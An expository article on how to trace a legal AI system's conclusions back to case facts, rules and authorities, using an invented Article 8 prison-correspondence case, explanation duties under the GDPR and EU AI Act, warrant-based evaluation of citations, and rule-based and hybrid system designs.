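# Tracing a Legal AI System's Conclusions to Case Facts and Legal Principles

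## What it means to trace a legal conclusion

A legal conclusion states how the law applies to a particular situation, for example that a will is void, that a dismissal was unfair, or that the state violated a person's right to privacy. Lawyers expect a conclusion to rest on established facts and on law that applies to those facts, with steps in between that they can follow. AI systems now predict or draft such conclusions. Tracing a conclusion means recording the links from it back to the facts, rules and principles said to support it, and this record is called the *trace*.

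A trace can misstate the law or misdescribe how the system reached its conclusion. The second error is a serious risk because a legal AI system may reach the right answer through reasoning no lawyer would accept, while its written explanation contains the reasons a lawyer would give.

### How lawyers build a conclusion

Legal reasoning has a conventional order, starting with an *issue*, the question to decide. The lawyer then finds a *rule* that governs the issue and cites an *authority* for it, meaning a legal source such as a statute, a treaty article, a precedent or a contract clause. The rule breaks down into *elements*, the conditions that must hold before its consequence follows. The *facts found* come next. They are narrower than the evidence because witnesses may disagree about what happened, and the court settles on one version. *Application* means matching the facts to the elements,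 and the *conclusion* follows from the match.

Suppose a will is invalid unless three witnesses have signed it, and a court must decide whether a particular will is valid. The court finds that two neighbours signed and that a nurse watched but wrote nothing. Watching is not signing, so the will is invalid. Most of the argument in real cases is about how the rule applies to the facts, such as whether the nurse's initials would have counted as a signature if she had written them. A careless trace leaves this step out, listing the statute and the facts without showing how the statute applies to them.

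The witness requirement is a rule in the strict sense used in *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967), which distinguishes rules from principles. A rule applies all or nothing. If its conditions hold, the consequence follows; otherwise, the rule contributes nothing to the decision. A *legal principle* has a weight that counts in favour of one result, but other principles may count against that result, and the judge has to decide how much each matters in the case. *Dworkin on rules and principles*, a short teaching summary, pairs the three-witness rule with the principle that no man may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin illustrated this principle with *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a grandson had murdered his grandfather, whose valid will left him the estate. The grandson met the conditions of the statute on wills, but the court refused him the inheritance.

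The German legal theorist Robert Alexy later made the idea more precise. He defined a principle as an optimisation requirement, under which people must realise some value as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Proportionality is the procedure for working out how far that is, by asking whether a measure serves its aim, whether a milder measure would serve it equally well, and whether the gain justifies the loss to the competing right.

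The distinction between rules and principles is less clear in practice, since rules have exceptions too. In *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, Billi (2025) requires any computer model of law to represent this "defeasibility", meaning that a rule holds unless contrary evidence, a principle or a higher-ranking norm displaces it. The distinction still matters when building a trace, because the trace can record element by element whether the facts satisfy a rule, but for a principle it has to record the considerations on each side and why one side outweighed the other. A trace that only cites "proportionality" doesn't let a reader check that weighing.

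### The running example

The following case is invented. It serves as the example throughout.

- **F1.** The applicant was in a remand prison, where the state holds people awaiting trial.
- **F2.** He wrote to his doctor about a chronic illness.
- **F3.** Staff opened and read the letters.
- **F4.** A prison rule let staff read every letter, whether or not anyone suspected smuggling.

The question is whether the state violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The court's *Case of Szuluk v. the United Kingdom* (2009) sets out the usual test. An interference with that right by a public authority breaches Article 8 unless it is in accordance with the law, pursues one of the legitimate aims listed in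 the article's second paragraph, and is "necessary in a democratic society" to achieve that aim. The test therefore has four elements. The applicant's claim depends on there being an interference, and if there is one, the state needs all three of the other elements to avoid a violation.

| Element | Question for the court | Facts that bear on it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Did a state body interfere with his correspondence? | F1, F2, F3 | Yes |
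| Legal basis | Did domestic law allow it? | F4 | Yes, assuming the rule is valid and published |
| Legitimate aim | Did it serve an aim that Article 8 lists? | F1 and F4, by inference | Yes: preventing disorder or crime |
| Necessity | Did it answer a pressing social need, in proportion to the aim? | F2, F3, F4 | No |

None of the four facts states the prison's aim. A reader infers it from the setting and the mention of smuggling, and an accurate trace marks that link as an inference. F2 appears twice for different reasons. He wrote letters, which makes "correspondence" relevant, and their medical content strengthens his side of the balance. In *Health care in prison*, the European Court of Human Rights gives the protection of prisoners' medical data paramount importance, partly because detainees who fear disclosure may not seek treatment.

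The last element, necessity, includes proportionality. In *Szuluk* the court explains necessity as a pressing social need together with proportionality to the aim pursued, and it leaves national authorities some room for judgment (the "margin of appreciation"). Article 8 is therefore a rule that contains a principle, because the first three elements can more or less be ticked off but the fourth requires weighing.

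F4 decides the weighing, and a similar real case shows why. In *Case of Jankauskas v. Lithuania* (2005), a former police investigator suspected of bribery complained to the European Court of Human Rights that a remand prison had opened and read all his letters, 362 by his count. The state lost solely on the question of necessity. The reading had a basis in Lithuanian law, and the court accepted that it aimed to prevent disorder or crime. The government argued that he might abscond or influence witnesses. The court agreed that this fear could justify some checks, such as on letters to dangerous persons, but not "an open licence for indiscriminate, routine checking" of everything he wrote and received.

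In *Petrov v. Bulgaria* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found fault with the rule itself. The Bulgarian provision for monitoring prisoners' letters did not distinguish between recipients, set no time limits and required no reasons in individual cases. The court found neither a pressing social need nor proportionality. It also doubted whether the monitoring had a proper legal basis, but left that question open because the measure failed on the other grounds. A sound trace may likewise leave some elements open once another has settled the matter.

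Without F4, the outcome is open. The European Court of Human Rights registry's *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that prisoners lose their liberty but keep their other Convention rights, and that the state has to justify each further restriction. But the court has repeatedly said that some control over prisoners' letters is compatible with the Convention, and F1 to F3 establish only that staff read a sick prisoner's mail. If F4 were instead that staff could read a letter only on reasonable suspicion of smuggling, and that they had such a suspicion about him, the state would have a reason specific to this prisoner and might well win. As F4 stands, the state has to show that reading his mail was necessary, and nothing in the file supports that.

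F4 also helps the state, which is easy to miss. The same prison rule that defeats the necessity argument supplies the legal basis. A trace that reports only that "F4 was important" doesn't show which of these roles it played, or whether the system accounted for both.

*Szuluk* shows why the necessity element should not be treated as mechanical. It too concerned letters to an outside doctor, but the prisoner was a convicted man recovering from a brain haemorrhage, and only the prison medical officer read the letters. The English Court of Appeal found this proportionate because it saw no less intrusive measure short of ending all scrutiny, and because a medically trained reader reduced the risk of abuse. On the same facts, the Strasbourg court found a violation. It gave more weight to his life-threatening condition, the ease of verifying the address and qualifications of the one specialist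 he wrote to, and the absence of any sign that he had abused the arrangement. Competent judges agreed on every other element but weighed these facts differently. The invented applicant's case is weaker than Mr Szuluk's in one respect, since a chronic illness need not threaten life, but stronger in another, since ordinary staff read his letters and the rule covered everyone's mail.

### Two kinds of system

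A *classifier* takes a text and returns a label with a score. To build one for Article 8, developers collect past judgments, keep the statements of fact, remove the court's reasoning and result, and train a model to predict the result. Given F1 to F4, it might return "violation, 0.87". The model converts words into lists of numbers and combines them (in current designs through attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the text more than others), and a final layer turns the combination into the score. The output contains no rule, element or reason. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) surveys such systems up to early 2023, along with others for retrieval and related legal tasks. Its table of settings shows that BERT, the model on which much of this work builds, reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that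 Longformer, a variant for long documents, reads at most 4,096. If F4 appears on page nine of a long statement of facts, such a model may never receive it, in which case F4 cannot have contributed to the prediction.

A *language model* asked whether the state violated Article 8 produces an answer token by token, each one depending on the question and the text so far. The answer may cover all four elements with citations, and the model may first write out its reasoning step by step, in a *chain of thought*. Even if the text looks like a finished trace, giving the reasons before the conclusion does not prove that they produced it, because the same process generates both. It also matters which component reached the conclusion. Billi describes a method, Chain of Prompts, in which a rule-based program draws the inference and a language model only puts the program's explanation into ordinary language,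 so the program is the place to look for the conclusion's cause.

Research on explanation in law has dealt mostly with classifiers. *Explainable NLLP*, a 2025 survey by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, covers 40 works and places most of them under classification, a category that includes outcome prediction. One of the early works, by Nikolaos Aletras and others in 2016, predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

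### Justification and causal explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of a legal answer may want to know whether the reasons support the conclusion in law (*justification*) or what made the system produce it (*causal explanation*). Resck and colleagues make much the same distinction between a "legal explanation" and a "model explanation", and point out that a model and a judge may reach the same decision because of different factors.

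We mostly accept a human judge's justification for a ruling without examining the thinking that caused it. In a legal AI system, the justification for a conclusion can differ completely from what caused the system to reach it, as two invented variations on the prison case show.

Suppose the classifier predicts a violation, and a separate text generator adds that the prison rule was disproportionate because it allowed staff to read all letters without suspicion. This reasoning is legally sound, and *Jankauskas* supports it. But when a tester deletes F4, the score hardly changes, and when she changes "doctor" to "brother", the prediction flips. The classifier was reacting to the medical vocabulary, so the trace justifies the conclusion without explaining what caused the prediction.

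Now suppose a different classifier comes with a tool that reports the phrase "remand prison" as the main cause of the prediction. When the tester removes F1, the prediction flips, perhaps because most remand prisoners in the training cases won. The trace is therefore an accurate causal explanation, but it does not legally justify the prediction, because being held on remand does not by itself make the reading of letters a violation.

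Both stories are plausible. Among the studies Resck and colleagues review, Bhambhoria and colleagues found that Longformer was more accurate than a simpler model but also more prone to spurious correlations. Valvoda and Cotterell found that the precedents their models relied on did not match those the judges used.

The technical literature distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people, here usually lawyers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations. It learns to imitate those explanations, but nothing ties its text to the model's decision. The first variation above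 has this setup. Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, also warns against confusing faithfulness with correct argument for the task, which exists independently of any model.

Scholars dispute whether law needs faithfulness at all. Resck and colleagues cite Robbins, as well as Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, for the view that an explanation should account for the legal outcome rather than the machine's internal process. Billi leans the same way, asking that each outcome come with probable and logical reasoning that a person can follow. This view has some merit, because a person who wants to appeal attacks the stated reasons, and a lawyer who uses the system for a first draft and then checks every step herself doesn't need to know how the system produced it.

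The argument weakens once someone relies on the system for more than one case. The classifier that reacted to "doctor" was right about F1 to F4. If the next case involves a prisoner whose medical letters staff opened on solid evidence of smuggling, it may well predict a violation again and give another well-written explanation. The good reasons it gave in the earlier case did not produce its prediction, so they were no evidence of how it would decide the next one. Resck and colleagues want both kinds of explanation, partly because only the model's own process can reveal bias. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that where legal consequences depend on faithfulness, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation removes the doubt that would have made someone check.

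Plausibility is also different from justification. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as being convincing towards the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. A lawyer's agreement is evidence that a trace is legally sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the lawyer looked up. A fluent paragraph that cites a nonexistent Strasbourg judgment can seem highly plausible to a lawyer who doesn't check the citation.

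## Setting the standard for each link in the trace

A trace has to be detailed enough for the people who will use it. Someone who has lost a case needs grounds for an appeal, and someone a company has turned down needs to know what to contest. Several laws entitle these people to explanations, and the wording of those laws is a starting point for deciding how much a trace must record.

### What the law requires

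Courts must give reasons for their decisions whatever tools they use. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights interprets its guarantee of a fair hearing as requiring courts to state the grounds of their judgments. A court need not answer every argument in detail, but it must address one that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the European Court found a violation because a Spanish appeal court had ruled against a tenant without addressing his argument that the claim was out of time. Article 93(IX) of Brazil's constitution explicitly requires courts to give reasons for all their decisions and makes any decision without them void. Both provisions concern justification. They entitle the parties to legal grounds they can challenge, but do not require anyone to explain the judge's thought process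 or the workings of the judge's software.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to causal explanation. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who face such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 can still apply when a human makes the final decision, because the EU's Court of Justice read it broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. An official who routinely signs whatever legal assessment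 a system drafts looks like a similar case, though *SCHUFA* did not decide that.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result that led the operator to refuse her.

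The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a form concise and clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every processing step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It did not adopt the list of an expert appointed by the Vienna court, who had wanted much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and a year's worth of other scores for comparison. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

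The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A convincing account of why someone is a poor credit risk would not satisfy Article 15 if the agency's program had computed the score in some other way. The person affected has no general right to inspect the model, but the agency has to know enough about its system to describe truthfully what it did. This is easy for a scoring formula with ten factors, but a neural network requires the kind of testing that much of the technical literature on explanation is about.

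The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to uses it classes as high-risk, many of them listed in Annex III. The entry on justice, reprinted by SpringLex (2024), covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61 gives the risk of bias, error and opacity as the reason. The AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission help site, gives the example of a system that drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates, which it considers too close to the decision for any exemption. Because the entry depends on the intended user, it would cover an Article 8 classifier marketed to national courts but not the same classifier sold to law firms for deciding which clients to take on.

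Three of the Act's articles matter for tracing:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13 requires the *provider*, who develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the *deployer*, who uses it, to interpret its output.
- Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right against the deployer. In the consolidated wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

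Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, so it can still apply when a human signs the decision, which complicates the use of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Articles 12 and 13 are in those sections and now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which kept the general starting date given in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application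 dates and transitional provisions*, a reprint of the amended text.

So Article 86 applies today, at least on paper, but a deployer has two arguments for delay. First, Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so arguably no Annex III system is high-risk before December 2027. Second, Article 111(2) exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended text doesn't specify how Article 86 fits with either provision. Anyone building for courts would still do well to treat Article 86 as binding, because a decent trace already contains what it requires.

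| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, European Convention | Courts owe the parties the grounds of the judgment | Applies |
| Article 93(IX), Brazil | Courts owe reasons for every decision | Applies |
| Articles 15(1)(h) and 22, GDPR | The organisation controlling the data owes the person the procedure and principles actually applied | Applies |
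| Article 12, AI Act | Providers must build in automatic logs | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 13, AI Act | Providers owe deployers what they need to interpret the output | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 86, AI Act | Deployers owe affected people the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, subject to the two arguments above |

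None of these provisions gives the affected person access to a model's internals. The closest is the confidential procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which may let a regulator or court see protected material that the person doesn't.

### Turning the duties into links

Phrases such as "main elements of the decision" are too general to check. A checker needs smaller pieces, each of which can be right or wrong by itself. Taken together, the duties imply six links, although no statute lists them in this form:

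- **Claim to element.** Each legal statement in the answer names the element it is meant to establish.
- **Element to fact.** Each element names the facts that satisfy it or defeat it, and marks any fact that the system inferred.
- **Fact to record.** Each fact points to the page or paragraph of the file where a reader can find it.
- **Claim to authority.** Each legal statement cites a source, down to the article or paragraph that supports it.
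- **Authority to version and jurisdiction.** Each source carries the date of the text used, the legal system it belongs to and its rank there.
- **Principle to considerations.** Where the law calls for weighing, the trace lists what counts on each side and why one side prevailed.

The standard for links to facts and the record comes mostly from data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required that the person be able to tell which of her data the system had used, and it noted that Article 15 separately lets her check that the data are correct. A trace that cites "the applicant's medical history" without a page number makes that check needlessly hard. The standard for the other links comes from the duty to give reasons, since a party can hardly challenge on appeal a rule that the judgment doesn't identify or a balancing exercise that it doesn't describe.

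A citation is incomplete without the version of the authority, though the omission is easy to miss. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) explains why the version matters. Legislatures usually amend a statute by stating only the new words, so anyone who wants the text as it stood on a past date has to apply each amendment in order. Courts can also change what a provision means without any change to its wording. Finally, the date a norm takes legal effect has to be kept separate from the date the official system records it.

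Suppose, in a variation on the prison case, that the legislature amends the prison rule from 1 March so that staff may read letters only on suspicion, but the official database does not show the change until May. Staff read the applicant's letters in April. A system that retrieved the rule that month would find the old text and report that domestic law allowed the reading. The law in force did not allow it, so the state would lose on legal basis before the court considered proportionality. The trace has to record both the date on which the stated law applies and the date on which the system retrieved the text, or nobody can tell how the error arose.

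A citation can also be too narrow. De Martim gives the example of item VI(b) of Article 150 of Brazil's constitution, which refers to religious entities and temples of any cult, together with their charitable organisations. The phrase has no legal consequence on its own. Readers need both the article's opening clause and the intermediate text above the phrase to know which public bodies the article restrains and what they may not do. A retrieval system that splits statutes into short passages may fetch the phrase without them, so the link should include any governing text the cited fragment depends on.

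De Martim analyzes only which norms apply and in what state, not what happened in the case. These questions need separate checks. A lawyer can use a law library to confirm that a citation is current, but needs the case file to confirm that staff opened the letters.

### When an authority warrants a claim

The links from a claim to its authority and from the authority to its version have received the most precise treatment. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose judging legal AI systems by *warrant*. They define it as a relation W(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* (or a note that there is none) and a legal context *k*. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court or other forum, the date of the analysis and the *procedural posture*, meaning the stage the case has reached. W holds when five conditions are all true:

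1. The authority exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the context *k*.
4. It is current on the date in *k*.
5. It has the legal status that the system gives it.

Only *consequential* claims need a warrant. In a tool for the public, a claim is consequential if a reasonable lay user might act differently because of it. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if it would need an authority in a memorandum or brief. For example, "you have 30 days" needs a warrant, but "deadlines vary" does not.

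Taranukhin and Shwartz use such a deadline as their example. A user has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

The rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) extends the limit to 60 days in cases that involve the federal government or one of its agencies, and the Department is such an agency. W therefore fails its second and third conditions, because the cited rule does not apply in this context and does not support a 30-day deadline for this user. Although the false deadline is earlier than the real one, it still harms a user who reads the answer in mid-June, who would give up an appeal that was possible until 30 June.

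If the Department were a private company, the same claim with the same citation would be correct. A check of only the sentence and its source can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in *k*. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that existing benchmarks would miss the error in the Department's case for this reason. LegalHalBench scores whether cited statutes exist and are relevant, and CitaLaw scores whether a citation matches the sentence it accompanies. The 30-day answer cites a real and relevant rule, and "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) says 30 days" is a true sentence.

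They list eight ways in which warrant can fail. The examples below are invented, and apply each one to the prison case.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer cites a Strasbourg judgment that the court never gave. |
| Attribution | It cites *Jankauskas* for the claim that prisons may never open a prisoner's letters. The court accepted that some checks are justified. |
| Authority status | It presents the English Court of Appeal's view in *Szuluk* as the last word, although the Strasbourg court disagreed. |
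| Jurisdiction | It relies on a United States ruling about prison mail to decide an Article 8 claim. |
| Temporality | It quotes a prison rule that the state had repealed before staff read the letters. |
| Procedural posture | It tells the applicant to go to Strasbourg at once, when he has not yet used the remedies in his own country's courts. |
| False-premise compliance | Asked why the court approved routine reading of letters in *Jankauskas*, it makes up reasons instead of correcting the question. |
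| Epistemic overreach | It states that the prison rule was a valid legal basis, although nothing in the file shows that the state had published it. |

A single answer can fail in several of these ways. Annotators record the context and the source's status and give each claim one of seven support labels, rather than checking every sentence for all eight failures. *Direct* support means that the source states the proposition and the case meets all its conditions. *Inferential* support needs a further legal step, such as applying a definition or an exception. *Partial* support means that the source supports only a narrower claim, as the 30-day rule does. The remaining labels are *contradiction*, *no address* (the source is on topic but silent on the point), *out of scope* (wrong place, date, status or stage) and *unsettled*.

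Partial support is probably the most useful label for someone building a trace, because when the source supports only a narrower claim, the system can make that claim instead.

Taranukhin and Shwartz score the system's behaviour separately. Depending on the information the system has, the right behaviour may be to narrow a claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. Without this second score, a system could avoid every unwarranted claim by refusing to answer anything.

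They also weight errors by the harm they could do. Let *E* be the set of consequential claims in an answer, *F* the faulty ones among them (those that lack support, go too far or rest on an inapplicable source), and *w*(*c*) the risk weight of a claim. The weighted error is then the faulty claims' share of the total weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in F} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in E} w(c)}$$

An answer might contain three sound low-risk claims, each with a weight of 1, and one wrong deadline with a weight of 5 (both weights are invented here). One claim in four is wrong, but the weighted error is 5/8, or about 63%. The result depends heavily on the weights, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want them fixed in advance and reported with a sensitivity analysis.

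Their evidence so far is a small pilot with six prompts, each designed to provoke a particular failure. They wrote three answers to each prompt by hand: one that applies the default rule, a refusal, and one limited to what the authorities allow. They extracted 42 claim-authority pairs from the 18 answers. Every answer passed the checks that its sources were real and relevant, yet five of the six default-rule answers failed on warrant. The sixth passed because the default rule was right for its prompt, an appeal against a private company. All six refusals passed on warrant but failed on behaviour, because in each case the system could have said something useful and correct.

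The pilot shows that people can apply the labels and that the labels identify errors that citation checks miss. It cannot show how often real systems fail, because no system wrote any of the answers, though other studies have measured citation errors in deployed tools. The pilot also does not show that two lawyers would agree on the labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect less agreement on inferential support and procedural posture than on whether a source exists. They acknowledge that there would be less reason to collect warrant scores if the scores rarely changed the verdict that simpler metrics give.

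The time this takes is a fair objection. They estimate 10 to 20 minutes per prompt for a first pass in a narrow field, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult items, or 125 to 250 expert hours for a benchmark of 250 prompts. A language model could propose labels to save expert time, but they warn that automated judges make the same kinds of mistakes as the systems under test, and they want experts to confirm the labels on high-risk claims. A firm that can't do this for every answer could start with deadlines, eligibility and choice of court, where a wrong claim does the most damage.

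### The prison case, link by link

The running example needs two additions to complete the links. Suppose the case file contains the detention order on page 1 (F1), copies of the letters on pages 3 to 5 (F2), the prison's mail log on page 7 (F3) and the prison rule on page 9 (F4). Suppose also that the Convention bound the state when staff read the letters.

| Claim and its element | Facts and where to find them | Authority | Support |
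|---|---|---|---|
| Staff interfered with his correspondence (interference) | F1, p. 1; F2, pp. 3–5; F3, p. 7 | Article 8(1); *Jankauskas* | Direct |
| Domestic law allowed the reading (legal basis) | F4, p. 9 | The prison rule itself | Partial: the file does not show that the rule was valid and published |
| The reading aimed to prevent disorder or crime (legitimate aim) | Inferred from F1, p. 1, and F4, p. 9 | Article 8(2); *Jankauskas* | Inferential |
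| Reading every letter was not necessary (necessity) | F2, pp. 3–5; F3, p. 7; F4, p. 9 | Article 8(2); *Jankauskas*; *Petrov* | Inferential, by analogy |

The second row shows how a label can improve the trace. The earlier analysis assumed that the prison rule was valid and published. With the label, the trace should narrow the claim to "domestic law allowed the reading if the rule was valid and published when staff relied on it", and include a request for the missing document. Without a valid rule, there would still be a violation, because the reading would have no legal basis. But the reason for the violation would change, and so would what the state has to put right.

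The prison rule also serves in the table as both a fact about how the prison operated and the authority for the claim that domestic law allowed staff to read the letters. The fact needs a page number, and the legal claim needs the version of the rule in force when staff read the letters. If they read them two years ago and page 9 reproduces this year's text, citing page 9 is not enough to support the legal claim.

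The trace also needs to give each judgment's legal status correctly. The Strasbourg court is not formally bound by its earlier decisions, though it seldom departs from them without good reason. Calling *Jankauskas* "binding precedent" would therefore misapply a common-law label. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue more generally that each legal system needs its own categories of authority.

Every entry in the table concerns law and evidence. The same table could accompany the classifier that reacted to the word "doctor", and even with every cell correct, it would misdescribe what produced the classifier's prediction. To meet a standard like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the builder needs to add an entry for each link stating what evidence there is that the system used that fact or authority, or "unknown" if the system hasn't been tested.

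The necessity row still lacks its weighing, and here the support labels give less help, because they suit rules better than principles. The last of the six links has to do this work in words:

- **For the state:** he was in a remand prison (F1), smuggling is a real risk there, and the court accepts some control of prisoners' letters.
- **For the applicant:** the letters were medical (F2), staff read them as well as opening them (F3), and the rule required no suspicion of anyone (F4).
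- **Why his side prevails:** the risk of smuggling could justify reading a letter that staff had reason to suspect. It does not explain why they had to read all of them, and the file gives no reason specific to him.

The third entry is the one a system is most likely to leave out and the one an opponent would attack. It also yields a prediction. In the earlier variation, where staff reasonably suspected him of smuggling, that reason no longer applies, so a system that had really relied on it should become much less confident of a violation.

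## Choosing a system design that keeps its sources

The six links are much easier to record while a system runs than to reconstruct afterwards, and how many it can record depends on its design. A program that applies written rules can log each rule as it applies it. A classifier returns only a label and a score, so someone has to reconstruct the other links. Hybrids and retrieval systems fall between these two. In a hybrid, a language model prepares formal rules or facts, and a logic program uses them to reach the decision. In a retrieval system, a language model searches a legal database and cites what it finds.

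None of the four designs keeps every link between a conclusion and its sources. The trace usually breaks where ordinary language is converted into another form, such as a yes-or-no input, a logical formula or a paraphrase with a citation.

### Rule and argument models

In the oldest design, people write the law as explicit rules and a program applies them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces the approach to TAXMAN, a 1977 system for reasoning about tax law, and to a 1986 paper in which Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program.

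The Article 8 test from the prison case fits on one line. Let *I* stand for interference, *L* for legal basis, *A* for legitimate aim and *N* for necessity. There is a violation *V* when

$$V = I \land \lnot (L \land A \land N)$$

With *I*, *L* and *A* true and *N* false, *V* is true. The program's log lists the four values and the rule that combined them. The program uses nothing else to reach its answer, so the log necessarily shows its actual reasoning from the inputs onwards. If each rule is also recorded with the treaty article or judgment it came from, a lawyer can find the legal grounds in the same log.

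Necessity is harder to write as a rule because it involves weighing. Argument models handle it with *factors*, recurring patterns of fact that favour one side. "The letters were medical" and "the rule required no suspicion" favour the applicant, while "the prisoner was on remand" favours the state. A precedent can supply the reason to prefer one set to the other. *Jankauskas* supports the applicant on similar facts, so the program sets *N* to false and logs the judgment together with the factors on both sides. The log therefore records the link from a principle to its considerations, which most other designs leave out.

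Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon built a model of this kind for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and reported in 2023 that it agreed with 97% of the court's decisions. The meaning of that figure depends on who assigned the facts of each case to the model's factors. Suppose a researcher reads a finished judgment and enters "inadequate time to prepare the defence" because the court wrote exactly that. The court has already done the hardest part, and the agreement shows that the rules reach the court's result from the court's own findings. This is useful for checking whether a draft judgment is consistent with earlier ones, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do with a raw case file in which the parties dispute how much time was adequate.

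The prison case has the same weak point. The whole dispute is about *N*, and if a clerk ticks "not necessary" without giving a reason, the log will show a valid derivation that rests only on that tick. A builder can reduce the problem by asking smaller questions, such as whether the prison rule required suspicion, and by recording who gave each answer and which page of the file supports it.

### Hybrids of a language model and a solver

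In a hybrid system, a language model drafts rules from the legal text, extracts facts from the case file, or does both. The conclusion then comes from a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

Simpson and colleagues describe one such system, the Eligibility Module. Their company, Aethis, is piloting it in UK immigration work, where it prepares assessments for solicitors to review. Each answer comes with what they call a provenance chain. One requirement for British citizenship, for example, is a test on life in the UK, with exemptions for people under 18 or at least 65, for medical reasons and by official discretion. For an applicant of 70 who never sat the test, the chain would run as follows:

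1. The solver returns "eligible" on this requirement, with the condition that made it true: the applicant is at least 65.
2. The condition belongs to a named rule in a stored and versioned set, which an auditor can open and read.
3. The rule carries a citation, made up of a document identifier, the path to the section and a direct quotation of the clause.
4. The citation leads to the official text on legislation.gov.uk or GOV.UK.

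The citation in step 3 was created when a language model wrote the rule. The model receives the source text in pieces, each with a tag such as "BNA1981#Schedule1/P1.1", and is instructed to attach the right tag to every rule it drafts. A separate program looks up the tag and stores the quotation. If the tag is missing or invalid, the program searches for the passage most similar in meaning, but Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this fallback may pick a closely related but incorrect clause. An auditor therefore needs to know which method produced each citation, so the builder should log that as well. Even a valid tag proves only that the clause exists, not that the rule has the same meaning.

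Simpson and colleagues separate the work into finding the sources, turning them into rules and executing the rules, and they guarantee only the last step. If the language model misreads the Act, the solver will consistently apply the misreading.

#### The experiment on nested exceptions

Guaranteed execution is worth having because language models sometimes lose track of exceptions to exceptions. Simpson and colleagues tested this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), but not on orbital missions (*C*), and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (*D*). A person satisfies the requirement when this formula is true:

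$$(B \land \lnot C) \lor D \lor A$$

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails *A* and *B* but meets *D*, so the answer is "eligible". Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this wrong in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 got it right every time.

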